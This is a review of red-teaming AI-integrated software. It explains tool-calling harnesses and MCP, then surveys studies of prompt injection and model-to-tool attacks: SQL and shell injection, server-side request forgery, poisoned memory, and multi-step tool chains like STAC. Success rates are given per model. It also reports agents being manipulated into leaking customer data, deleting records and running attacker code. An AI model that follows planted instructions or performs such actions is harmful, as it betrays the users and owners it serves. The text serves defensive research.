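# Agent-based red-teaming of AI-integrated software: testing how models and tools interact

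## Background: models that call tools, and what a red team does

In AI-integrated software, a language model's output determines what ordinary components do, such as which query a database runs, which command a shell executes or to whom a mail program sends a message. In *LLM in the Middle*, a review of 198 works on attacks and defences, Moia, Sanz and colleagues (2025) write that such systems inherit the threats of common software and add new ones, which come from the model and from the way developers connect it to the rest of the system. Agent-based red-teaming searches for flaws at that connection. Language-model agents act as attackers, try inputs against the software and analyse the results, so that its owners can repair the flaws before a real attacker exploits them. The method depends on how a model, which produces only text, comes to operate a database.

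### One ticket, step by step

Suppose an online shop runs a support assistant, and a customer writes a ticket saying that order 1042 hasn't arrived and asking where it is. The assistant has three tools, which are ordinary functions: one queries the orders database, one searches the shop's help pages, and one sends a reply. The harness is the code around the model that builds its prompts, runs its tool calls and returns the results. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the harness in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and the support assistant would work in much the same way.

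First the harness assembles a prompt. In Codex, the prompt contains a definition of every available tool and a list of items, each with a role that indicates how much weight it should have (system, developer, user and assistant, from most to least). The shop's prompt would contain its standing instructions to the assistant, the name, description and argument format of each of the three tools, and the customer's ticket.

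The model then returns either a final message or a tool call. Here it returns a call with the tool name `query_orders` and the argument `order_id: 1042`. Nothing has happened in the database yet. According to Anthropic's developer guide *How tool use works*, the model "never runs anything on its own". It receives the format of a tool's arguments and, later, the result, but never the code that produces it.

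The harness, which is ordinary code, then extracts the order number, puts it into a query and runs the query under the shop's database account. The model has no password and doesn't need one, because the harness uses its own access to carry out whatever request the model produces.

The database returns a row showing that the parcel was dispatched on 3 December, with a note from the courier. The harness appends both the call and the result to the prompt and queries the model again with the whole conversation. The model returns a call to `send_reply` with the text of a message. The harness sends the message and appends the confirmation, and the model then responds with a plain message instead of another call, which ends the loop. Handling this late parcel took two calls, but Bolin notes that a coding agent could make hundreds in a single turn.

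A trace is the ordered record of messages, tool calls, arguments and results in one run. It matters more to a tester than the assistant's reply, because the assistant can query someone else's order and still give a polite, correct reply, and only the trace shows the query.

### Tools from other people's servers

The shop's engineers could write every tool themselves, but they will often connect tools that others run, usually through the Model Context Protocol (MCP). Anthropic introduced MCP in 2024 to link AI applications with outside systems (Granados, *MCP 2026 changes the rules*, 2026). The MCP specification names three parts: a host (the AI application), a client inside the host that handles the connection, and a server that offers tools and data. If the courier runs an MCP server with a parcel-tracking tool, the shop's client requests the server's list of tools, and the harness can place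 their names and descriptions in the prompt beside those of the shop's own tools. The July release announcement (Model Context Protocol, 2026) put downloads of the main development kits at close to half a billion a month.

Two details of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) affect security. First, a tool's description is text from whoever runs the server, and the MCP rules for tools require clients to treat the annotations that describe a tool's behaviour as untrusted unless the server is trusted. Second, since the July 2026 version, the protocol keeps no session between requests, so a server that has to remember something, such as a shopping basket, returns an identifier that the model copies into its later calls. The Model Context Protocol (2026) notes on the release candidate present this as an advantage, since the model can carry identifiers from one tool to another. It also means that text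 the model writes determines which basket is used. For servers that authenticate their callers, the rules for tools describe such an identifier as "a name, not a capability" and advise checking on every call that the caller has a right to it.

A harness's safeguards also don't necessarily cover tools that come from outside it. Bolin writes that the sandbox for shell commands in Codex covers only Codex's own shell tool, and that tools from MCP servers have to enforce their own limits.

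### Where untrusted text gets in

By the time the model makes its second tool call, the prompt may contain text from several unrelated people. In the support assistant, strangers' text can enter the prompt in five ways.

| Entry point | In the support assistant | Who may have written it |
|---|---|---|
| User message | The ticket | Any customer |
| Retrieved page | A forum thread that the help search returns | Any forum member |
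| Tool result | The courier's note in the database row | The courier, or a customer who left delivery instructions |
| Tool description | The text explaining the tracking tool | Whoever runs the courier's server |
| Stored memory | A note the assistant saved from an earlier ticket | Whoever steered that earlier conversation |

The database row is the easiest to overlook because it comes from the shop's own system, even though one of its fields contains text that a stranger typed. Untrusted text saved to memory has the longest-lasting effect because it can influence later conversations. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers from Google, several universities and other companies, describes a flaw in ChatGPT's macOS app that let an untrusted document or website write to the app's saved memories. The app then sent the user's later conversations to an outside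 server.

All five kinds of text reach the model as a single sequence of tokens, which are numbered fragments of text. The shop's instructions and the courier's note are stretches of that sequence. Developers mark the stretches with role tags, and model makers train their models to give some roles precedence over others, but the tags don't reliably determine which role a model assigns to a piece of text. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, trained simple classifiers to detect from a model's internal activity which role it assigned to each token. They tried the classifiers on a conversation about gardening with gpt-oss-20b, a model whose weights OpenAI has published, and found that style affected the scores far more than the tags did. Text in the style of the model's own reasoning scored 85 per cent as "reasoning" under the correct tags, 83 per cent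 with no tags, and 85 per cent when tagged as the user's words.

### Prompt injection

Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. It is direct if the user types it and indirect if it is in content that the agent reads. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, a post by David C for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, gives a harmless example of indirect injection. A recruiter's program asks a model to score CVs, and one candidate has hidden a line in their CV telling the model to approve it. Whether an injection is direct or indirect depends on who counts as the user. A customer who writes to the support assistant is its user, so an injection in the customer's ticket is direct. The same text is an indirect injection if the assistant reads it because an employee has asked it to work through the day's tickets.

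The term "prompt injection" dates from 2022. Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2023) introduced indirect prompt injection in *Not what you've signed up for*, when most work assumed that the attacker was the user. They demonstrated it on Microsoft's Bing Chat, where text hidden from the user on a web page influenced the model as it read the page, and on synthetic applications built on GPT-4. They also distinguished passive delivery, in which the attacker leaves text where a search will find it, from active delivery, such as emailing an assistant that processes the inbox.

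*A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Hashemi Natanzi and Tang, 2026) defines jailbreaking as getting a model to violate its safety policies, and prompt injection as getting a model or application to treat the attacker's content as instructions. The difference matters for the support assistant, whose job includes sending delivery addresses to customers. Doing so breaks no safety policy, but it causes harm if the address goes to the wrong customer.

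Security engineers recognise this pattern. Schneier (2024), in *LLMs' Data-Control Path Insecurity*, compares it with the old telephone network, which carried control signals on the same line as voices, so a caller could operate the switch by whistling. Phone companies fixed this in the 1980s by moving the signals to a separate channel. SQL injection is a similar problem in databases. A visitor types a fragment of SQL, a query language, into a web form, and the database executes it. Parameterised queries prevent this by sending the visitor's text to the database separately from the command, so the database cannot run the text as a command.

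David C thinks the comparison with SQL injection is dangerous because it suggests that language models can be cured in the same way. He argues that a model doesn't distinguish data from instructions and only predicts the next token, so the flaw may never be fully curable. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) places prompt injection in the same family as SQL injection, but reaches nearly the same practical conclusion that developers have to separate data from instructions outside the model.

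Putting all of a model's input in a single stream is a design choice, though. *Multi-Stream LLMs* (2026) trained two small models, with 4 and 7 billion parameters, each in an ordinary version and a version that receives different inputs in parallel streams. Injection attacks succeeded less often against the parallel versions on nearly every benchmark, even though those versions had no training against attacks. The result is encouraging, but the models were small and experimental, and some attacks still succeeded.

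### Source, sink and taint

Testers use terms from the analysis of ordinary programs to describe how a stranger's text reaches a damaging operation. A source is a point where untrusted data enters, and a sink is a sensitive operation that such data must not control. GitHub's *CodeQL zero to hero part 3* (2024) gives a typical source, the username that a visitor submits to a website. If the program inserts that name into a database query, the query is the sink. Taint is a mark that an analysis attaches to data from a source and tracks as the data moves. The mark remains when the data is changed, so if a program computes `y = x + 1` from a tainted `x`, then `y` is also tainted. Semgrep, a code scanner, reports a finding when tainted data reaches a sink without being checked or made safe on the way.

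This scheme is harder to apply to a language model, because no line of code links the words of the ticket that goes in to the arguments of the tool call that comes out. *Make Agent Defeat Agent*, by Liu, Zhang and colleagues, still applies the term "taint-style vulnerability" to agents, for flaws that let malicious prompts exploit security-sensitive operations. The term has merit because both ends of the path, the ticket and the tool call, can still be inspected.

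Some such paths are necessary, since the assistant can't look up an order unless the order number gets from the ticket to the database. The path becomes a flaw when the ticket can also determine, through the model, whose orders the query may read. A parameterised query doesn't prevent this, because `order_id: 1043` is a well-formed argument even if order 1043 belongs to someone else. Only an ownership check in the surrounding code will stop the query. Flaws in which attacker-influenced content passes through a model and causes a conventional component to do harm are called model-to-tool vulnerabilities, and their form depends on the component being misused.

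### Red teams

A red team is a group that an organisation authorises to attack it as a real adversary would, and to report how the attack went. The name comes from Cold War military exercises, in which a red side played the Soviet forces against a blue side. Computer security adopted both colours, red for attackers and blue for defenders. Unlike a vulnerability scanner, which checks for known faults, a red team has a goal, such as reading the payroll, and will combine several small weaknesses to reach it.

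In the early 2020s, developers of language models began using "red-teaming" in a narrower sense. Their red-teamers, at first people and soon other models as well, wrote prompts meant to draw harmful text out of a chatbot and judged its answers. Once models began to call tools, part of the older meaning returned, since a bad answer could now change a database. The term is still used loosely. *AgentFuzzer* (Wang, Siu and colleagues, 2025) describes its automated search for indirect prompt injection as a fuzzing framework, but one version of the paper has "fuzzing" in its title and another has "red-teaming". *VeriGrey* (Zhang, Kang and colleagues, 2026) calls a very similar activity "blue teaming" because an agent's own developers, users or other stakeholders carry it out.

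Every test needs a threat model, which states what the attacker can control, what they can observe and what they want. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang distinguish, among others, a user who can only send prompts and read the answers, an outsider who controls a web page or document that the system may later retrieve, and a supplier who tampers with a plug-in or a tool's listing. For the support assistant, a tester might write that the attacker can file tickets and leave delivery instructions, cannot read the shop's prompt, and wants another customer's address. The threat model should also define what counts as harm. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* does not count a model's request for a prohibited action as a security violation if the system blocks the action before execution. A tester who counts requests would record the same run as a successful attack.

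### Fuzzing, and how a test knows it has found something

Much of the automation in this field descends from fuzzing, which tests a program by feeding it many slightly altered inputs. To test a program that reads dates from an order form, for example, the tester supplies a valid date, called the seed. The fuzzer mutates the seed at random, perhaps swapping a digit, deleting a hyphen, or repeating the year a thousand times, and runs the program on each variant until the program fails.

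This is blackbox fuzzing, because the fuzzer uses no information from inside the program. A greybox fuzzer adds a little code to the program to record part of each run, usually which branches the input reached, and uses that record as feedback. If 29 February sends the program down a branch that no earlier input had reached, the fuzzer keeps that date as a new seed and mutates it further, so the search moves towards unexplored behaviour. Zhang and colleagues report that OSS-Fuzz, a widely used service of this kind, has found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in 1,000 open-source projects.

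Standard fuzzing suits agents poorly in a few ways. Random changes to bytes turn a ticket into gibberish, so the mutations have to produce sensible language. Branch coverage is a poor guide because the harness runs the same lines of code whether the model requests a harmless tool or a dangerous one. Zhang and colleagues use the sequence of tool calls as feedback instead. The same input can also lead to different behaviour on different runs, so a single run without a failure is weak evidence that the agent handles that input safely.

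A test also needs an oracle, the rule or program that decides whether the test exposed a flaw. For the date reader, a crash is enough. When the support assistant fails, it keeps running and sends a polite, well-formed message with the wrong person's address in it. To catch this, a tester can invent a customer, give the record a unique street name, and log a failure whenever that street appears in a reply to anyone else. This check is easy to run and its results are hard to dispute, but it would miss a refund paid into the wrong account.

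## How a model's output reaches ordinary software components

The simplest model-to-tool vulnerability has one model step followed by one sink. Code *P* builds a prompt around the attacker's text *x*, the model *M* produces an output from that prompt, and the sink *S* is the component that acts on the output. The software computes S(M(P(x))), and it is vulnerable if an attacker can choose an *x* that makes *S* do something the attacker has no right to do. For the support assistant, *x* is a ticket, the model's output is a call with `order_id: 1043`, and *S* is the function that fetches a stranger's order.

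The Common Weakness Enumeration, a public catalogue of types of software flaw, lists improper validation of generative AI output as CWE-1426. *Security Debt in LLM Agent Applications* (Shen, Dai and colleagues) calls this flaw an LLM2Tool vulnerability, and *TaintP2X* (He, Wang and colleagues) calls it prompt-to-anything injection.

The harmful operation is usually an old one. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian (2026), in *From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation*, argue that the model carries the attacker's influence to a component that already had too few checks on its input, and seldom creates the underlying weakness. Security engineers call a model in this role a confused deputy, meaning a program that uses its own privileges on behalf of someone who lacks them. The paper describes eight classes of LLM-mediated web attacks, five based on documented cases and three constructed by analogy.

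### Eight routes from a prompt to a sink

Database queries are the oldest documented route. A chatbot that answers questions about a database may have the model write each SQL query. The model then turns a plain-English request for the whole table of users into a valid query. Parameterised queries no longer help, because the model writes the entire query and not just a value inside it.

Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian's example for shell commands is a case that Snyk Labs published in 2025. An MCP server for Amazon's cloud offered a tool that ran command-line instructions, and its code let a caller append a second command to the permitted one. Such servers often run on a developer's own machine, where an outsider can't connect to them. But the developer's coding assistant can, and it also reads files from code repositories. Hidden text in one of those files could make the model add a command to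 an innocent request, such as one to list the developer's cloud storage.

*Make Agent Defeat Agent* describes an agent that passed the model's reply to Jinja2, a template engine. Template engines build pages or emails by replacing expressions such as `{{ 6 * 7 }}` with their values. The agent used the reply as the template itself, so Jinja2 evaluated any expression the reply contained. A suitable expression can run operating-system commands.

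When a web page renders a model's output, the harm happens in the user's browser. Johann Rehberger showed in 2024 that DeepSeek's chat page displayed the model's answers without neutralising the markup in them, a flaw known as cross-site scripting. If an answer contained a script, the browser ran it, and the script could read the user's login token.

An attacker can access another user's record without any code. In a case reported in 2025, a shop's public chatbot took an order number from the conversation, passed it to a lookup function and returned the details without checking who was asking. This is almost the same flaw as the support assistant's. The order numbers followed a predictable pattern and the shop did not limit requests, so a stranger could collect other customers' email and delivery addresses.

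The three constructed classes follow the same pattern. In server-side request forgery, an attacker makes a server fetch an address that the attacker cannot reach directly, such as an internal administration page. Here, the model supplies the address. In the XML class, a chatbot writes documents for an older system whose parser follows declarations inside them, including any that insert a file from the server's disk. In the last class, a malicious web page makes the user's logged-in browser send a forged request to the assistant's memory, which stores a false note for the model to read later.

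The evidence in that paper is constructed, but server-side request forgery has also been found in practice. It was already among the 35 known vulnerabilities on which He and colleagues tested their scanner. The XML class has weaker support, and it isn't among the 14 types of flaw that Shen and colleagues found in agent applications.

### TicketOracle

Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian tested the server-side request class on TicketOracle, a concert website they built that includes a chat assistant. The assistant has one tool, which sends a request to a given web address and returns the response, cut to a fixed length. The public part of the site holds events, prices and reviews. A separate administration interface can list and delete users, and its only protection is that it accepts connections only from the machine it runs on. The assistant runs on the same machine, so its tool can reach the interface.

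The attacker in their threat model can chat with the assistant and post reviews, has no login, and guesses the addresses of administration pages from common naming habits. Four of the five scenarios are direct attacks through the chat:

- **Port probing:** the assistant contacts a chosen port on the server, and its reply reveals whether a service is listening there.
- **Data leak:** the assistant fetches the list of users and repeats their details.
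- **State change:** the assistant fetches an address that deletes a user or an event, and reports the confirmation.
- **Blind change:** the deletion happens in the same way, but the server returns an empty response.

In the fifth scenario, the attacker plants the instruction in a concert review, and an innocent user triggers it by asking about that concert.

The site has two system prompts. The plain one places no limit on addresses. The hardened one lists the permitted addresses and event names and tells the model to refuse everything else. In April 2026 the researchers ran each attack ten times against each of seven models. They counted an attack as successful when the assistant made the request and repeated the result to the user. For the blind change, they required only a log entry showing that the request had arrived.

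| Target model | Port probing | Data leak | State change | Blind change | Planted review, plain prompt | Planted review, hardened prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 6 | 10 |
| Qwen3 Coder 480B | 9 | 10 | 10 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-oss 120B | 3 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 0 | 7 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
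| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The four direct attacks in the table ran under the plain prompt. Under the hardened prompt, all of them failed against every model.

The application was the same for every model and would have sent any request it received, so the differences between rows come from the models. These differences don't fit a single scale of caution. Gemini 3 Pro Preview refused every port probe and every blind change but made all ten ordinary state changes, so a tester who tried only the port probe would have passed the model.

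Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian conclude that the vulnerability lies in the application's architecture, while the chance of exploiting it depends on the model. They measured only the model's effect. They built TicketOracle with no address check in its code and didn't test a version that had one. Their argument about the architecture is still good, because code that rejects internal addresses would stop the request whichever model wrote it. A clean result for GPT-5.2 therefore applies only to that model on that site. If the owner switches to a cheaper model, the same site may fail every test.

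The results of zero successes in ten trials should also be treated with caution. The trials ran one after another in a single conversation, so each prompt contained the earlier attempts and the model's answers to them. Claude Opus 4.6's refusals to probe ports shrank from long explanations to nearly single words. The ten trials are therefore closer to one long trial than to ten independent ones. Even if they had been independent, ten failures would be consistent, at the usual 95 per cent level, with a true success rate of about one in four. The researchers also didn't tune their attack texts to the models that refused.

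The result for Llama under the hardened prompt is the hardest to interpret because the researchers changed the attack along with the prompt. Successful attacks rose from six to ten, and the researchers write that hardening amplified the attack. But the review they planted against the hardened prompt contained extra text claiming that the list of permitted addresses had grown, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the new prompt from that of the new review. The result does show that the list did little to protect Llama, since it existed only as text in the prompt and a stranger's review overrode it.

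### Prompt-to-SQL injection

Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian also tried techniques from the first study of prompt-to-SQL injection, but these didn't work on the newer models they tested. That study, *From Prompt Injections to SQL Injection Attacks* by Pedro, Carreira and colleagues (2023), examined chatbots built with LangChain, a popular library for connecting models to other software.

The researchers built a job marketplace with two database tables, one of users and one of job postings. When a visitor asks for the best-paid jobs in London, LangChain sends the model the question, a description of the tables and a form with blank fields for a query, its result and an answer. The model fills in the query and stops. LangChain runs the query, writes the real result into the form and sends everything back so that the model can complete the answer. No person or program checks the query before LangChain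 runs it, and the chatbot's database account had permission to run any statement on any table.

The study presents seven attacks on GPT-3.5, each repeated 30 times. Three targeted chatbots with LangChain's standard prompt and deleted a table, changed a record and copied out the users' details. Two got past prompts that forbade changes to the database or access to other people's data. The last two were indirect: the attacker put text in a job posting, and the chatbot later read it while answering another user. Every attack succeeded in all runs against each type of chatbot the researchers tested it on, except one indirect attack, which worked in 60 per cent of runs against the type that can make several queries.

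Pedro and colleagues chose the seven as representative examples from a larger number of attempts, and they describe an attacker who refines a prompt until it works. These rates therefore measure how reliably a finished attack repeats, not how often a new attempt would succeed.

The published version, *Prompt-to-SQL Injections in LLM-Integrated Web Applications* by Pedro, Coimbra and colleagues (2025), extended the work beyond the test site. The attacks also worked on LlamaIndex, a rival library with very similar code for turning text into SQL. A hired red team found such flaws in all five real applications it examined. The researchers' automated detection tool found 48 per cent of the red team's attacks, an early sign that automated searches could miss many of them.

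Newer models have made the specific prompts outdated. A better model would not fix the chatbot's unrestricted database account, because that account is part of the application. Pedro and colleagues knew of no way to write a prompt restriction that would provably hold against every input.

### LLMSmith and the search for code execution

Some applications run code that the model writes, which is more dangerous than passing its output to a database. For example, to answer a question about a spreadsheet, the model writes a short Python program and the application runs it. If an outsider can control what that program does, they can run code of their choice on someone else's server, which is called remote code execution (RCE). *Demystifying RCE Vulnerabilities in LLM-Integrated Apps* (Liu, Deng and colleagues, 2023) presents LLMSmith, a tool for finding such flaws.

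LLMSmith searches backwards from the sink, a function that executes code, such as Python's `exec`. It finds the library's files that mention the sink and works out which functions in them call it. It then looks for the callers of those functions, and continues until it reaches a function that application developers use directly. This produces a call chain, a list of functions leading from the developer's call to the dangerous operation. LLMSmith doesn't track what data moves along the chain, so a person has to check whether an outsider can influence that data.

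Searching only the relevant files made the method fast. LLMSmith extracted 51 call chains from 11 libraries in under a minute, while PyCG, a general tool for the same job, found 13 and did not finish analyzing LangChain within a day. Of the 51 chains, 44 could lead to arbitrary code execution. The researchers reported 20 vulnerabilities. Developers confirmed 17, and 13 received entries in CVE, the public register of known vulnerabilities.

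They then tested 51 applications that might contain the flaws. A chatbot that can't run code may still give a plausible answer when asked to run some, so LLMSmith first requests results that a model can hardly guess, such as the hash of a random string. Twenty applications passed this check. The researchers exploited 17 of the 51 applications, 16 of them through code execution and one through SQL.

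The other 34 applications weren't necessarily well defended. Thirteen had stopped working for unrelated reasons, and ten couldn't run code. Only two were protected by the way they ran code, which was in the visitor's browser rather than on the server. Access to source code mattered a great deal. Attacks succeeded against 14 of the 24 applications whose code was public and three of the 27 whose code wasn't.

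*TaintP2X*, which He and colleagues presented in April 2026, searches in the opposite direction. It marks whatever a model call returns as tainted and follows it forward to any of 236 sink functions, which cover files, databases and network requests as well as code. A model's output is dangerous only if an outsider can influence it, and many programs send their model a fixed prompt. *TaintP2X* uses a language model to discard those cases, which LLMSmith left to human checkers, and also to discard paths on which the program already checks the output.

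Of the 35 known vulnerabilities, *TaintP2X* found 27, LLMSmith found 17 and AgentFuzz, which tests running agents, found seven. The comparison favours *TaintP2X*, which only reads code, because the other two tools couldn't set up a working copy of many of the applications. *TaintP2X* then scanned 4,772 public repositories and reported 101 suspicious paths in 75 of them. Of these paths, 74 ended in code or commands and nine in server-side requests. Developers had confirmed seven vulnerabilities by publication, so most of the 101 paths were still unconfirmed.

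### How common the flaws are

A scanner's findings depend on what it was built to look for. Shen and colleagues instead started from flaws that people had already reported. They gathered 221 vulnerabilities in the 50 agent applications with the most GitHub stars, a rough measure of popularity, using the CVE register, the projects' security notices and their public bug reports. They then sorted the vulnerabilities by the part of the application where each arose.

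The largest group, 95 flaws, was in the user interface and resembled flaws in any web application. Another 68 were in the tools, and in 52 of those the application had used the model's output as a tool's argument without adequate checks, the most common single cause in the collection. Seven more flaws arose where a program parses the model's output and three where a browser displays it. Together with the 52, these make 62 flaws, or 28 per cent, that fit the definition used here. Shen and colleagues' figure for flaws specific to agents is higher, at 37 per cent, because they also count problems such as poisoned files in a knowledge base.

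They also found LLM2Tool vulnerabilities hard to repair. Developers had tried to fix 159 of the 221 flaws and failed in 43 cases, 24 of which involved LLM2Tool vulnerabilities.

A stricter count found a far smaller share of vulnerabilities that involve a model. Ma, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities*, collected 2,888 vulnerabilities in 230 open-source AI components and had five researchers reconstruct how an attacker would exploit each one. Exploiting only 41 of them, about 1.4 per cent, required a model to take part. In 20 of these, the software ran the model's output as code. In seven, it ran the output as a database query, and in another seven, the model chose a tool or its arguments. Just over half of the 41 had the highest severity rating.

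Differences in what each team sampled probably explain most of the gap between 28 and 1.4 per cent. Popular agent applications exist to connect models to tools, whereas a list of AI components includes libraries that load model files or serve web pages and never act on a model's output. Ma and colleagues also excluded every case with insufficient evidence. Neither figure measures how many flaws remain undiscovered.

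Counts of security advisories by project can't settle the question either, because an advisory for an agent may concern an ordinary fault, such as one in its login page. Help Net Security's *Prompt injection still drives most agentic AI security failures in production* reports 57 advisories for n8n, a workflow platform, and 22 for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

### Hard cases for the definition

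Some tools are exploitable without any model. Shen and colleagues describe a LlamaIndex search function that pasted the user's words straight into a database query, so a visitor could carry out an ordinary SQL injection by typing SQL. Three of the 20 vulnerabilities reported in the LLMSmith paper also don't depend on the model's output, because an attacker triggers them with a file or a direct web request.

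The MCP server for Amazon's cloud is less clear-cut. Anyone who can call its tool directly can inject a command, which is a conventional fault. On a developer's laptop, however, an outsider may be able to reach the tool only through the coding assistant. A workable test is whether the attacker in the threat model could still reach the sink without the model. By this test, the server has a conventional flaw when it's open to a network and a model-to-tool flaw when it isn't. The code needs the same repair in both cases.

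The forged write to memory happens in two stages. First, the malicious page sends a request, and the memory service accepts it even though the user never intended it. This is a web flaw that has been familiar for years, and it involves no prompt injection because the model isn't running at that point. Days later, the model reads the stored note. In an example from Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian, the note falsely names the attacker's wallet as the verified one for payments. A filter that looks for commands could miss this note because it contains no instruction. If the assistant can make payments and sends money to that wallet, the case qualifies as a model-to-tool vulnerability with a stored intermediate step. An assistant that can only talk would still have a corrupted memory, but no tool would have acted wrongly.

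A harmful answer falls outside the definition, however serious, if no component acts on it. In *Identifying and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in LLM-Integrated Applications*, Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2023) poisoned the database behind a shopping chatbot so that the chatbot would give customers toxic replies. By human judgement, the attack succeeded in 78 to 84 per cent of cases with GPT-3.5 and 88 to 100 per cent with GPT-4. The harm came from what customers read, and no query, command or payment went wrong.

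The same rule excludes one of the seven prompt-to-SQL attacks, in which a planted job posting made the chatbot tell other users that there were no jobs, because the database did nothing improper. Text output can still count if a software component acts on it. If the chatbot's answer contains a script and the page runs it, the browser is the sink. If the support assistant puts one customer's address into a message to another, the harmful output is only text, but the case counts because `send_reply` delivered it.

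## Attacks that need several tools or a stored intermediate step

An attack that starts with a ticket can take several tool calls to reach a damaging operation. The agent might properly make each call in its work, but the sequence causes harm. Researchers call such flaws compositional, and they appear to be common. According to *Securing Multi-Tool AI Agent Chains With Dynamic, Real-Time Compositional Policies* (2026), the agent-testing tool *ChainFuzzer* (2026) confirmed 365 flaws in 20 open-source applications, and 302 of the flaws needed more than one tool.

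### Two safe tools that leak together

Suppose the shop gives its support assistant two more tools. `make_packing_list` writes the day's names and addresses to a file in a working folder, where the warehouse staff collect it. `attach_file` attaches a document from the same folder, such as the returns form, to a reply. The tester reuses the invented customer whose unique street name must never reach anyone else.

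The tester runs `make_packing_list` alone. The tool writes the street address to the file and the assistant sends nothing, so the tool passes. The tester then resets the shop to a clean state, to keep the tests independent, and runs `attach_file`. The folder now holds only the returns form, so this tool passes too. Later, a stranger submits a ticket asking the assistant to update the packing list and attach the newest document. The assistant makes the same two calls in a row and sends the stranger every address on the list.

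The leak occurs only when a tool attaches a file after `make_packing_list` has changed the state. The separate tests miss it because each starts from a clean state. Once someone has seen the sequence, the repair is easy because the two tools only need separate folders.

Reading the code doesn't reveal the problem either. Zha, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Agent Smith in Action* that neither function calls the other, so an analysis that follows calls through the program finds no link between them. The two are linked only when a model or a user chooses to run one after the other.

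Their scanner, SCAN-MCP, looks for such links on MCP servers. For every ordered pair of tools on a server, a language model judges whether one tool could supply data to the other or prepare the conditions for it. The scanner then joins the pairs into chains of up to four tools. On a sample of 100 servers it reported 20 harmful chains, and analysts reproduced 19 of them in a sandbox. When the analysts ran only the last tool of each of these 19 chains, from the same clean state and with the same privileges, the harm did not occur in any of them.

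The analysts called the tools themselves, so these results show that the servers permit the sequences, but not how often a model would choose them. The scanner reported 8,422 chains across 10,121 servers, but the team checked only those in the sample.

Trying every sequence of tools soon becomes impractical. A server with 22 tools has 462 ordered pairs, 9,240 sequences of three different tools and 175,560 of four, even without varying the arguments. In April 2025, Simon Willison described on his blog a dangerous combination that is much quicker to look for: private data, untrusted instructions and a way to send data out. The support assistant's address list contains private data, its tickets can contain untrusted instructions, and its replies can send data out.

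### How one step reaches the next

In direct passing, the harness appends one tool's result to the prompt, and the model copies part of it into the arguments of the next call. The trace contains the text in both the result and the later call, so a tester can search for it. In indirect passing, one call stores data outside the conversation and a later call reads it. The packing list is passed this way. The model supplies only a filename, so the addresses may never appear in the trace.

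| Carrier | What an earlier call leaves | How it takes effect later |
|---|---|---|
| File | A packing list with addresses | Another tool attaches the file to a message |
| Database record | A false delivery instruction | A query returns it as the shop's own data |
| Search index | A misleading help page | A search presents it to the model as reference material |
| Environment variable | A changed program setting | The next program inherits the setting |
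| Memory | A false note about the user | The harness adds the note to a later prompt |

Some steps pass on no data but create a condition that a later step needs. Zha and colleagues found an example in a widely used MCP server that lets an agent operate a web browser. The agent opens a website the attacker controls and clicks its button for choosing a file. It then calls the upload tool with the path of a private file on the user's machine, and the browser sends that file to the attacker's site. The analysts issued these calls themselves in a sandbox. In a real attack, the page or a prompt would have to get the model to choose the private file.

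Opening a page and clicking a button look like ordinary browsing, and the upload tool does what it is named for. When Zha and colleagues reported the chain, the vendor at first considered it outside the project's security scope. About two weeks later, it fixed the problem by changing how the server handles upload paths.

### STAC and the attacker as user

In *STAC*, Li, He and colleagues (2025) automated the writing of harmful sequences. In their example, a user makes a series of requests to a file assistant that each sound like tidying up. The user asks it to compress an important document into a ZIP archive, then to delete the original because the archive holds a copy. Later, the user asks it to free disk space by deleting all ZIP files, which destroys the only remaining copy.

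The method, Sequential Tool Attack Chaining, builds and runs each case in four steps:

1. GPT-4.1 proposes a chain of two to six tool calls in which only the last does harm.
2. A verifier, also GPT-4.1, executes every call in a simulated environment and repairs those that fail.
3. Qwen3-32B writes user messages that could plausibly have led to every call except the last. These messages, with the calls and their results, form a ready-made conversation history.
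4. A planner, again GPT-4.1, continues the conversation with the target agent and has up to three messages in which to obtain the last call.

A GPT-4.1 judge counts an attack as successful only when the agent fully achieves the attacker's goal. The researchers produced 483 cases this way, in four detailed environments (banking, travel, office work and spam filtering) and 62 simpler ones.

Li and colleagues tested eight models from 2024 and 2025 as agents. GPT-4.1 carried out the harmful goal in 87.4 per cent of cases after one message and 93.4 per cent after three. Six other models reached between 91.3 and 95.0 per cent after three messages. Magistral Small reached only 77.8 per cent, but it rarely refused, and the researchers attribute its lower score to a lack of skill.

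These rates measure only whether the target agents took the final step, because the history presented the earlier steps as already done. Much of the success also didn't depend on the sequence of steps. On the 390 cases from the detailed environments, a single message with the same final goal and no build-up succeeded 72.8 per cent of the time, compared with 95.1 per cent for the full method. Some of that difference may come from the full method's extra messages.

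Li and colleagues tried four defensive prompts on GPT-4.1. The most effective one told the agent to weigh the harms and benefits of each tool call for everyone affected, in light of the whole conversation, before making it. The attack's success rate after one message fell from 87.4 to 58.6 per cent, but by the third message it had risen to 86.7 per cent. *AgentLAB* (2026) has since adapted the attack method, using GPT-5.1 as the planner and an attacker that rewrites its messages when progress stalls.

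### Whole chains in coding agents

In *Compositional Exploits in Autonomous Coding Agents*, Shah and Kathrotia (2026) tested agents that had to carry out the chains themselves. In their basic example, a configuration checker with no network access reads a file containing passwords and writes a report to a scratch folder. A notifier, which has no permission to read the password file, then sends the report to an outside address.

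The benchmark has 360 attack tasks and 200 harmless ones. The 280 core attack tasks cover eight kinds of harm, including stolen credentials, overwritten databases and altered build pipelines. The remaining 80 test hidden instructions in files or error logs, changes that cause damage only in a later automated build, and teams in which one agent divides the work and another executes it. The harmless developer tasks use the same 32 tools as the attacks, so a defence can't score well by banning tools.

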